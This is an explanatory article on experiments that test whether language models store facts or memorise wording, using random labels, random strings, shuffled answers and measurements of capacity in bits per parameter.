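# Testing whether language models learn facts or memorise text by training them on randomised and shuffled facts

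## What the tests try to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Such a model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It may have learned the fact in a form it can use in many different sentences, or it may have memorised only that sequence of words. It is hard to tell which for a famous fact, because the training text contains it in so many wordings that almost any question about it resembles one of them.

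Researchers therefore build a set of facts they control, in which the people do not exist or the answers are random. Each fact in this "fact set" is a triple of subject, relation and answer (a person, "born in", a city). They train a model on the fact set, then ask it for the facts in ways that did not appear in training. The meaning of a score depends on how the training works and on which of several senses of "learning" the researcher intends.

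### How a language model learns from text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average surprise at the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a correct token to which the model gave probability one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one with probability 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9, and one the model predicted with certainty adds nothing. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure (usually some variant of stochastic gradient descent) nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

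If the training text contains "Ingrid Solbakk was born in Oslo", the loss falls whenever the model gives "Oslo" a higher probability after "Ingrid Solbakk was born in", however it does so internally. This procedure does not depend on whether the sentence is true, and it does not distinguish learning the fact from memorising its wording.

A language model's loss on ordinary text never reaches zero, because most sentences could have continued in several ways. Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, put the loss of a model like Llama 2 7B at about 1.75 after training on roughly a trillion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% for the correct token. The loss on a name or a date can approach zero, but only if the model has stored the answer or can work it out.

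Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge text collection. It usually lasts about one epoch, or one full pass through the data, so the model usually trains only once on a fact that occurs once in the collection. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, often for many epochs. Most of the lower-compute experiments on facts use fine-tuning.

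LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to make fine-tuning more efficient. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and trains only an added product $BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 new weights, less than 1% of the original count. A low rank saves memory but also limits how much information fine-tuning can add to the model, which matters when the task is to store thousands of arbitrary answers.

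### Memorising a sentence and knowing a fact

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as information that a model has stored about its training data, "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered", whereas memorisation is tied to particular training instances. In the paper's example, a model has knowledge if it has stored the information that Paris is France's capital, but it has only memorised if it has stored just the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

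They add that knowledge can also be seen as memorisation, in a space of meanings instead of a space of words. An arbitrary fact can be stored but there is nothing in it to understand, so "memorising versus learning" is not a contrast between storing and understanding here. A model that knows Ingrid Solbakk's birthplace and one that has memorised the sentence about her have both stored something, and the tests try to determine what.

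Zucchet and colleagues base a measurement on the definition, using invented biographies. They write each fact with sentence templates and hold back a different selection of templates from training for each person. They then test the model on a template that appeared in training for other people but not for that person, so unfamiliar phrasing cannot explain a failure.

Researchers also compute the lowest average loss a model could reach with no information about individuals. Such a model could still use the overall distribution of answers, so its loss on the answer would equal the entropy of that distribution, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for four equally common cities. A lower loss on the held-back templates means the model has stored something about particular people.

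The definition leaves open how far a model must generalise to count as having learned a fact. A model that passes on one new template has shown that it doesn't depend on the old wording, but it might still fail on a question put the other way round.

### Four meanings of "generalising"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from one word. Researchers say that a model "generalises" when any of the following happens:

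- Its unrelated abilities stay intact. After fine-tuning on invented birthplaces, the model still answers questions about mammals or history correctly. Li and colleagues use the word this way when they report that language models fit random answers "while generalizing".
- It gives the same fact under new wording. Having read "Ingrid Solbakk was born in Oslo", it answers "Which city is Ingrid Solbakk's birthplace?" Where the training showed the fact only as running text and the test is a question, the usual name is extraction.
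- It combines or reverses taught facts. Answering "In which country was Ingrid Solbakk born?" requires joining her city to the city's country, which is called chaining if the model learned the two facts separately. "Who was born in Oslo?" requires running the taught link backwards.
- It predicts new facts from a pattern. The model says correctly where a person was born who never appeared in the training data.

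The last meaning is the standard one in machine learning, where generalisation error is the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Tests of arbitrary facts cannot use this meaning.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define "arbitrary" precisely. The correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers, independently of every other question, so knowing all the other answers doesn't help with this one. With 365 possible birthdays, the best guess for a new person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however many other birthdays the guesser has stored.

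OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion piece, makes the same point with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but it will make errors if it has to label them with the pets' birthdays, however advanced it is. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier contrasted facts like these with systematic facts such as arithmetic, where a learner can get unseen cases right because they follow a rule.

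A model trained to predict text can still answer a question when it doesn't know the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model should be expected to make such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

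Because the facts are arbitrary, a model's failure on unseen people doesn't show how it stores facts about the people it did see. Setting aside a random part of the data as a test set, which works well for telling cats from dogs, is therefore useless here. A useful test covers the same facts the model was trained on, but in a different form. If a model does beat chance on unseen people, the fact set is probably flawed, either because the answers leaked into the training data or because they were not arbitrary.

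Real facts are rarely completely arbitrary. A person called Linh Dao is more likely to come from Hanoi than from Quito, and a model can use such hints to score well without having stored anything about the person. Researchers randomise answers to remove these hints, an idea they took from work on images.

### Random labels on images

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, asked why image classifiers with far more weights than training examples work on new images. They took two standard datasets, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and replaced every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and it kept that label in every epoch. They then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

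With all the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
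| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR10 the networks reached zero or near-zero training error on randomly assigned labels. Their test accuracy was necessarily at chance. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the images by applying one fixed rearrangement of pixels to all of them, applying a separate rearrangement to each, or replacing the pixels with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. When only a fraction of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the fraction. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples described by $d$ numbers each. Their CIFAR10 images would require about 102,000 weights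 by this formula, and the small Inception network had 1.65 million.

This means that, in later experiments on facts, neither a perfect score on the training data nor a quick, smooth fall in the loss is evidence that a network has found any regularity in the data.

This result also challenged the classical account of why learning works, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to test error if the set of functions the training procedure can reach is simple enough. Because the network fitted random labels, training must be able to reach more than a simple subset of the functions a huge network can express, so the guarantee does not apply.

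Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the result does not contradict the theory, which specifies when success is guaranteed but allows that a network may succeed without a guarantee. They consider the puzzle unsolved because the newer explanations rely on a preference for "simple" solutions, and no theorem links that kind of simplicity to good performance on new data.

The experiment showed that networks can store 50,000 arbitrary labels, but not that they memorise true labels when there is an easier way to fit them.

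### Patterns first, noise later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) accepted that networks can fit pure noise and that traditional theory cannot explain their success. But they objected to the inference that networks learn real data the same way they fit noise.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network for a single epoch, 100 times from different random starting points, and recorded which examples it got right. If a network stored examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard. On real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if the easy ones fit a shared pattern. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right.

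In another experiment they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. So the network learned what the examples had in common before it learned the exceptions. They also found that the time needed to fit noise grows much faster with dataset size than the time needed to fit real data, which qualifies the earlier remark about a small constant factor.

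Later work supports this order. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a 100-class image set with half the labels shuffled. Before the network learned the false labels, it classified many of the mislabelled images by their true labels, which it had never been given. They argue that correctly labelled images of one class share features, so their pulls on the weights add up, while the pulls from randomly labelled images point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Early in training, the mislabelled images contribute a smaller share of the total pull as the dataset grows. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) rates the evidence that networks learn patterns early and memorise late as sufficient.

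Despite this order, memorising does not always harm generalising. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a small extra output layer to an ImageNet classifier and trained only that layer to predict random labels. The main network had trained only on true labels, yet by the end the extra layer got about 70% of the random ones right, so the network's internal features must have identified individual training images. When they penalised this memorisation, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on a smaller image set.

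These results need care when applied to facts instead of images, because fitting noise is no use to an image classifier but can be what a language model is supposed to do. A set of birthplaces has few shared patterns: the answers are cities, some cities are more common than others, and names give hints. Which person was born in which city is noise in Arpit and colleagues' sense, yet it is what the model is meant to learn. A model that fits this noise may have learned the facts, or only the sentences that state them.

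### Four invented people

A toy set of facts illustrates what each kind of randomisation can and cannot reveal. The four people are invented, but their names were chosen to suit their cities.

| Person | Original answer | Random answer | Shuffled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Solbakk | Oslo | qv7t2m | Lisbon |
| Tiago Varela | Lisbon | 9xkd0r | Hanoi |
| Linh Dao | Hanoi | hb3w8z | Oslo |
| Mateo Quispe | Quito | t5ny1c | Quito |

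Randomising the answers replaces each city with a random string, so the answer can't be predicted from the question. Shuffling the answers reassigns the same four cities at random, so each answer is still plausible but no longer linked to the person. Shuffling the sentences leaves all four facts unchanged but presents their sentences in a new order in each epoch.

Now imagine three idealised models. A pure memoriser completes a sentence correctly if the prompt matches its training text word for word, and otherwise picks one of the four stored answers at random. A fact-learner has stored the link between person and answer, free of the wording. A name-guesser has learned nothing from the fact set and names whichever city suits the name. If the taught answer counts as correct, their scores out of four are these, with lucky guesses averaged:

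| Model and test | Original answers | Random answers | Shuffled answers | Sentence shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure memoriser, training wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pure memoriser, new wording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fact-learner, training wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fact-learner, new wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Name-guesser, either wording | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Randomising the answers exposes a model that guesses from names, but it doesn't separate a model that memorised the text from one that learned the facts, because both score full marks on the randomised answers. Rewording the questions exposes memorisation, but if the original answers are kept, a model can still guess them from the names. To show that a model knows a fact, an experiment needs both answers that nothing else predicts and a question that was not in the training data.

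Shuffling the sentences appears to make no difference in the table because this memoriser works one sentence at a time, but it does block a cruder shortcut. If the four sentences always came in the same order, a model could reduce its loss to zero by learning each city's position in the passage (the third is Hanoi, for example) without using the names. Asked about one person in isolation, it would be right only about the person in the first sentence, apart from lucky guesses. When the 24 possible orders are mixed, position no longer predicts the city, so the model has to use the name. Each sentence still appears word for word, however, so shuffling alone cannot rule out that the model has memorised the four sentences.

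### Why a fair shuffle sometimes changes nothing

Mateo Quispe keeps Quito in the shuffled column. Redrawing until everyone has a new city would spoil the test, even though his unchanged city looks like a mistake.

Stephenson and colleagues explain why false image labels can still give information about the true ones. Suppose there are three classes, a, b and c, and the experimenter never lets an example keep its true label. A false label of a then means that the example belongs to b or c, so features that reveal the true class also help to predict the false label. A model can therefore do better than chance without memorising.

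If the four people's cities are shuffled fairly, the name-guesser's hunch that Ingrid comes from Oslo doesn't help, because each city is equally likely to be her taught answer. If the experimenter forbids matches, the hunch rules out Oslo, and a guess among the other three cities is right one time in three instead of one in four. With only two people, the ban would force a swap, and anyone who knew the original facts could work out both taught answers. The advantage shrinks as the number of possible answers grows (with 200 cities, the odds go from 1 in 200 to 1 in 199), but allowing matches avoids it with no extra work.

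A fair shuffle usually leaves some original facts unchanged, so the scoring has to allow for them. If every answer is different, an average of one person keeps their original answer, however large the set. If 1,000 people share ten equally common cities, about 100 keep their original city. A model that had learned all the original facts but nothing from the shuffled set would then score about 10%.

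## Training on random strings to measure how much a model can store

If a researcher draws every token independently and with equal probability, the text has none of the hints that real answers contain. It has no grammar or topic, and no part of it helps to predict another. A model can do no better than chance on such a string unless it trained on that string, so any improvement over chance is memorisation. The researcher can also express the improvement in bits, because the exact amount of information in the string is known.

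For a random string over 26 letters, the best average loss a model can reach without memorising is $\ln 26 \approx 3.26$. Text with patterns has no such obvious baseline, because a model can predict some of it from the patterns it has learned. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compare a German speaker and an English speaker who have both learned a German paragraph by heart. Both can recite it, but the German speaker had less to memorise. To correct for this in a model, they train a second model on the same data without the string being tested. They count the string as memorised only when the first model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the second model ever reached on it.

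*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists two further advantages of random strings. A random string can't have appeared in a pretrained model's training data, and the researcher can set its length, alphabet and entropy exactly.

### Counting the stored bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that someone with the model can encode the text in fewer bits than someone without it. They prefer this to testing whether a model can produce a training text, since a model might answer "What is $2^{100}$?" by calculating, without having memorised the answer.

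Let $H(X)$ be the number of bits needed to describe a dataset $X$, and $H(X \mid \hat\Theta)$ the number still needed by someone who has the trained model $\hat\Theta$. The total information the model holds about the data is

$$\text{mem} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta).$$

Some of this is generalisation, such as grammar or arithmetic, which would help with new data too. Let $\Theta$ stand for the process that really generated the data. Unintended memorisation is what the trained model adds for someone who already knows that process:

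$$\text{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta).$$

Generalisation is the remainder, $\text{mem} - \text{mem}_U$.

These quantities describe probability distributions, but an experimenter has one dataset and one trained model. Morris and colleagues therefore replace them with code lengths. A standard compression method, arithmetic coding, can use a model's predictions to encode a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, which is the summed loss in base 2. For a trained model $\hat\theta$ and a reference model $\theta$ that stands in for the true process, the estimate for one text is

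$$m(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\} - \log_2 p(x \mid \theta).$$

The maximum prevents a negative result when the trained model predicts the text worse than the reference does. With random data the reference is exact, because $N$ sequences of $S$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ contain $NS\log_2 V$ bits.

Most of the experiments used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and sequences of 64 tokens. Each token then carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and each sequence carries 704. Suppose a trained model gives every correct token in a sequence a probability of one half. Encoding the sequence with the model then takes one bit per token, or 64 bits, so the model has stored $704 - 64 = 640$ bits about it.

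Morris and colleagues measured a model's capacity by training it on larger and larger random datasets until the total number of stored bits stopped rising. They used the GPT-2 architecture, with 1 to 8 layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, and trained each model from scratch for a million steps. One model with 1.06 million weights levelled off at about 3.75 million bits, enough to store about 5,300 sequences of 704 bits each. Given 20,000 sequences, it could store an average of 188 bits of each. Its loss would stay at about 8.1 bits per token (5.6 in natural logarithms), compared with 11 bits for a model that had stored nothing.

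The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits in each weight increased the amount stored by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

### Real text beyond the capacity

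Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, after removing duplicates. Nobody knows the true process that generates web text, so they used a model trained on far more data as the reference. As the dataset grew, the information stored about particular texts rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as the model replaced details of single texts with patterns that held across many.

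Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The timing of the improvement fits this explanation, but they also saw loss worsen and then improve on random strings, which have no information in common. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model making fewer confident wrong predictions.

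The experiment also showed that a model can complete a training text verbatim without having memorised it. Given the first 32 tokens of a training text, models trained on very small datasets could always produce the rest. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training texts about as often as texts they had never seen, so their successes came from general patterns of the language.

Even then, models memorised some text, most of it unusual. Of the 20 sequences that one model trained past its capacity had memorised most strongly, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or other non-English text, although the training set was mainly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token.

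Large language models train on far more text than they can store. If a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for large models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes.

### Guessing first, memorising later

Speicher and colleagues tracked how memorisation proceeds during training, which a capacity figure doesn't measure. They took pretrained models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families and trained each for 100 epochs on a random string of 1,024 letters, drawn from the first 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters of the alphabet.

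Most models went through two phases. In the guessing phase, the model learned which letters occurred in the string and spread its probability almost evenly over those letters. Accuracy rose quickly to that of a random guess (50% with two letters, 3.8% with 26) and stayed there. In the memorisation phase, which began after about eight epochs in Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B, the model started to favour the correct letter at each position, and accuracy climbed more slowly towards 100%.

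Models guessed less accurately on strings from larger alphabets but memorised them faster. They reached full accuracy first on strings from 13- and 26-letter alphabets. Llama2-13B memorised the strings from two- and four-letter alphabets last, and Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not fully memorised them after 100 epochs. When the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common, which lowers the entropy, memorisation slowed as it did with smaller alphabets. So alphabet size affects memorisation speed only by changing the string's entropy.

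The models took fewer epochs to memorise a 1,024-letter random string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet than one drawn from a two-letter alphabet, even though the first holds about 4,800 bits and the second only 1,024. Lack of capacity can't explain the difference, because a model with a billion weights could hold billions of bits. Speicher and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for many of their findings.

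Llama2-13B skipped the guessing phase because it could infer the alphabet from about 100 tokens of context. The phase returned when the researchers switched to non-Latin alphabets. Accuracy on random strings therefore has to be compared with the accuracy of guessing from the alphabet, which the model may reach from context alone. The models also memorised the letters in no particular order, so a test for long verbatim runs can miss a string the model has partly memorised.

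Models memorise random strings faster with practice. Speicher and colleagues found that models trained on one random string after another memorised the later ones faster. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models from scratch on 100,000 random binary sequences of 100 bits each. When they replaced all the sequences with new ones, accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The sequences had no meaning or structure, so learning from one exposure is not in itself a sign of understanding.

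### Why estimates of capacity differ

Published estimates run from about 0.5 to nearly 4 bits per parameter. The best-known figure for facts comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, who trained models on invented biographies and found about 2 bits per parameter. They work out the minimum a model must have stored to reach its observed losses $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$:

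$$N\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + NK\log_2\frac{D^C}{e^{p_2}} + KD\log_2\frac{T^L}{De^{p_3}}.$$

The first term counts the names of $N$ people, drawn from $N_0$ possible names. The second counts $K$ attributes per person, each built from $C$ pieces chosen from a list of $D$. The third counts the lists, whose entries are strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $T$. A higher loss reduces the count.

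*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses biographies of this type and estimates that they contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding names. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the information about each person would take about 24 parameters.

The estimates differ partly because the models were trained for different lengths of time. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter requires 1,000 exposures to each fact, and it drops to 1 bit with 100 exposures. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a model with 2.2 million weights. With full fine-tuning, the model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly.

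Regularisation probably helps explain why the lowest estimate from random labels is only 0.785 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), a study of delayed generalisation, in which a model fits its training data long before it succeeds on new data. To measure capacity, Song and Ye trained models with about 5,500 to 21,000 weights to predict one random label after four random tokens. Their settings included strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details. They also subtracted bits for confident errors, whereas Tan and colleagues count a sequence with a negative score as zero. Song and Ye did not measure how much each choice affected the estimate.

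They also found that, over the range they tested, memorising a dataset took roughly $12\,e^{11.1f}$ epochs, where $f$ is the fraction of the model's estimated capacity that the dataset would fill. That is about 37 epochs for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half. A model near its limit may therefore seem full when it only needs more training.

Nguyen and colleagues' estimate of 0.5 to 1 bits also depends on their scoring rule, which counts all 100 bits of a sequence once a model predicts 90% of them correctly, and none before that. Some sequences appeared more often than others in training, and the rarest came up only about 40 times in the longest runs.

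The choice of which weights to count can change the answer even more. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a set of random subject, relation and answer triples. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so they argue that earlier work underestimated transformers' capacity.

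The largest set had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The model that memorised it had 4,617 weights outside its embedding table, or about 150 bits for each of those weights. But the embedding table, which holds a separate row of numbers for every entity, made up 99% of the model. Counting all the weights, the figure was 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for each of the six largest sets. The logarithmic result concerns the width of the network and doesn't show that a weight can hold far more than 2 bits.

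| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, full fine-tuning | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, LoRA | 2.0 to 3.4 per trained weight |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
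| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the figures from Morris and colleagues and from Allen-Zhu and Li into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, to relate a model's size to how many facts it can hold. The range seems reasonable as an order of magnitude for well-trained models, but it is too wide to determine whether a particular training run had enough capacity, especially with LoRA.

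In Tan and colleagues' tests on the small model, a rank-1 LoRA stored 2.39 bits per trained weight and a rank-16 LoRA stored 3.40. With about 37,000 trained weights in each case, LoRA stored more on the feed-forward layers (3.06 bits per weight) than on the attention layers (2.03). Because storage is limited, a failure in later tests with random answers may only mean that the trained weights were full.

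### What structure leaves over for arbitrary facts

The capacity experiments fill a model with one kind of material, but an ordinary language model also has to store grammar, common phrases and rules of inference. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (February 2026) argued that arbitrary facts get only the storage left over after the model has stored this structure, and worked out what a model short of space should do with them.

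Their main result belongs to rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits are needed to keep errors below a given level. They treat the facts as a small random selection from a huge universe of plausible statements. The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. As facts become a vanishing share of the universe, the minimum storage per fact approaches

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N),$$

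the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of confidence on facts, $\mu_K$, differs from the distribution on all other statements, $\mu_N$.

If training penalises errors by logarithmic loss, the best strategy gives the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction $q$ of the false statements. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of storage per fact. With 3 bits per fact, one false statement in eight would look as certain as the facts, and each further bit would halve that share. A model short of space would therefore make confident errors instead of forgetting facts, and no confidence threshold could separate those errors from the facts.

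A separate argument concerns how much space the facts get. Let $W$ be the trained weights, $\Theta$ the structure in the data and $K$ the arbitrary facts, and let $I$ denote the information that one quantity carries about another. The chain rule of information theory gives

$$I(W; \Theta, K) = I(W; \Theta) + I(W; K \mid \Theta).$$

If the facts are independent of the structure, knowing the structure can't reduce what the weights reveal about the facts, so the last term is at least $I(W; K)$. Hence

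$$I(W; K) \le I(W; \Theta, K) - I(W; \Theta).$$

Suppose a model with a million weights can hold 3.6 million bits and uses 3 million of them to store structure. The remaining 600,000 bits would hold the attributes of about 12,600 invented people, compared with about 75,600 if the model stored nothing else.

The argument assumes that the facts are independent of the structure, that the total stored has a limit, and that training stores the structure first. The first assumption is only roughly true of real facts, while the capacity experiments suggest that the second holds. The argument depends heavily on the third because the inequality is symmetric, so swapping $\Theta$ and $K$ would imply that structure gets only the capacity left over by the facts.

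Guo and Li argue that models learn common patterns first because these lower the loss on many sentences at once, and they cite Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn patterns before noise. They also cite Pan and colleagues' experiment with 400,000 synthetic profiles, in which a model with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and one with 7.2 million weights got almost all of them wrong. That fits the theory, but four exposures may simply be too few. Morris and colleagues' web-text experiment is more relevant, because the models stored less information about single texts as they got better at general patterns.

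A model also may not use all its capacity. Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B with LoRA to recognise 10,000 valid 13-digit numbers. It stored about 0.27 bits per trained weight at rank 2 and 0.17 at rank 4, roughly a tenth of what Tan and colleagues measured. Guo and Li attribute the low figures to LoRA's limited ability to reshape a model. But doubling the number of trained weights raised total storage by only about a quarter, so the task may not have required much more storage.

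### A random string has no other wording

Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as independent of wording, so random strings can't test for it. A string of 64 random tokens has no meaning, so it can't be reworded the way a sentence about Ingrid Solbakk's birthplace can. The researcher can only show part of the string and check how the model continues it. Basareh and colleagues' triples look more like facts but have the same limitation, because each subject and relation is a single token and the test uses the same two tokens as the training.

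Storage measurements can sometimes show that a model has found a rule connecting its facts, because the rule saves space. When Basareh and colleagues made every relation symmetric, so that each fact implied its reverse, smaller models could store the same number of facts. This saving appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, symmetric facts took as much space as random ones.

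A model can't save space this way when it stores an arbitrary fact about one person. Two models could each store all 47.6 bits about every person in a set of biographies, but one might answer reworded questions while the other could only complete the original sentences.

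## Fine-tuning on questions with random answers

A random string can't be reworded, but a researcher can train a model to give it as the answer to a question, then reword the question. In June 2024, Li and colleagues at the company Lamini published an experiment that included the training but not the rewording. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 until its loss on random answers was close to zero, and reported that it still answered unrelated questions correctly.

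On 3 September 2025, one of the authors withdrew the paper from arXiv. He wrote that he wanted to revisit experiments, "specifically figure 5", which shows the loss curves for Lamini's own architecture with added "memory experts". He did not single out the simpler experiment on ordinary Llama 3. Later measurements of LoRA by others make the result of that simpler experiment plausible, but the paper gives too little detail to support most of its conclusions.

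### Two training runs with similar loss curves

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as whether reindeer can fly. Li and colleagues made two training sets from some of these questions, one with the true answers and one with random strings instead. They trained Llama 3 8B on each set for 100 epochs, using LoRA with a rank of 32 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$.

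The researchers expected the random answers to be harder to learn because they can't be inferred from the questions. But both runs reached a loss near zero, and the researchers describe the loss curve as mostly unaffected by the switch to random answers. They also ran tests with Mistral, another open-weight model, and with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but published curves only for Llama 3 and detailed settings only for TruthfulQA.

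The similarity of the curves is hard to interpret because a pretrained model should predict true answers better than random ones before fine-tuning starts. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, before any training on random tokens, needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode random sequences that contain only 704 bits of information, because its predictions followed the patterns of ordinary text. Training had to remove this excess before the model could store anything measurable. The advantage on true answers may be large if Llama 3's undisclosed training data already contained TruthfulQA.

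The form of the answers may have hidden some of this difference. In the only random answer that Li and colleagues print, the string replaces a date at the end of an ordinary sentence ("He climbed the south tower in ..."). If most words in the other answers were also left unchanged, those words would have brought the two average losses closer together. Li and colleagues also do not say whether the average included the question's tokens, or how many questions they used.

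The paper describes the strings as 32 characters long in one place and as 32-bit strings in another, but 32 bits is only enough information for about six random characters. The correct length is probably 32 characters, because the printed answer contains 32 capital letters and digits if one ignores a hyphen and a space that look like the result of line breaks.

### Six sample answers

Li and colleagues asked both fine-tuned models questions from outside the training set to see whether memorising random strings had damaged the model. They published no scores, only a table of six questions with the answers. Both models answered four of them correctly: what cats should drink, how the victims of the Salem witch trials died, whether all mammals are vertebrates, and whether Apple computers can get viruses.

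Both models got a question about ribs wrong. The model trained on random answers cited a study in which men had 2.3 to 3.4 more ribs than women, while the model trained on true answers gave men 14 ribs and women 12. The remaining question, which was in the training set, asked which tower of the Golden Gate Bridge Dave Aguilar climbed and when. The model trained on true answers gave the correct date, May 1981, and the other gave a random string. The table doesn't include the string from the training set, so readers can't check whether the model reproduced it. The caption also describes only five of the six questions.

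Four correct answers are weak evidence that the rest of the model's knowledge survived. If fine-tuning had destroyed a random quarter of the model's correct answers, there would still be about a 32% chance that all four survived ($0.75^4$). Li and colleagues also write that a model with 0% accuracy on a precise recall task and one with 100% had about the same MMLU score, but they don't give the scores. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) does report benchmark scores, which declined after Llama 3.1 8B was taught new facts.

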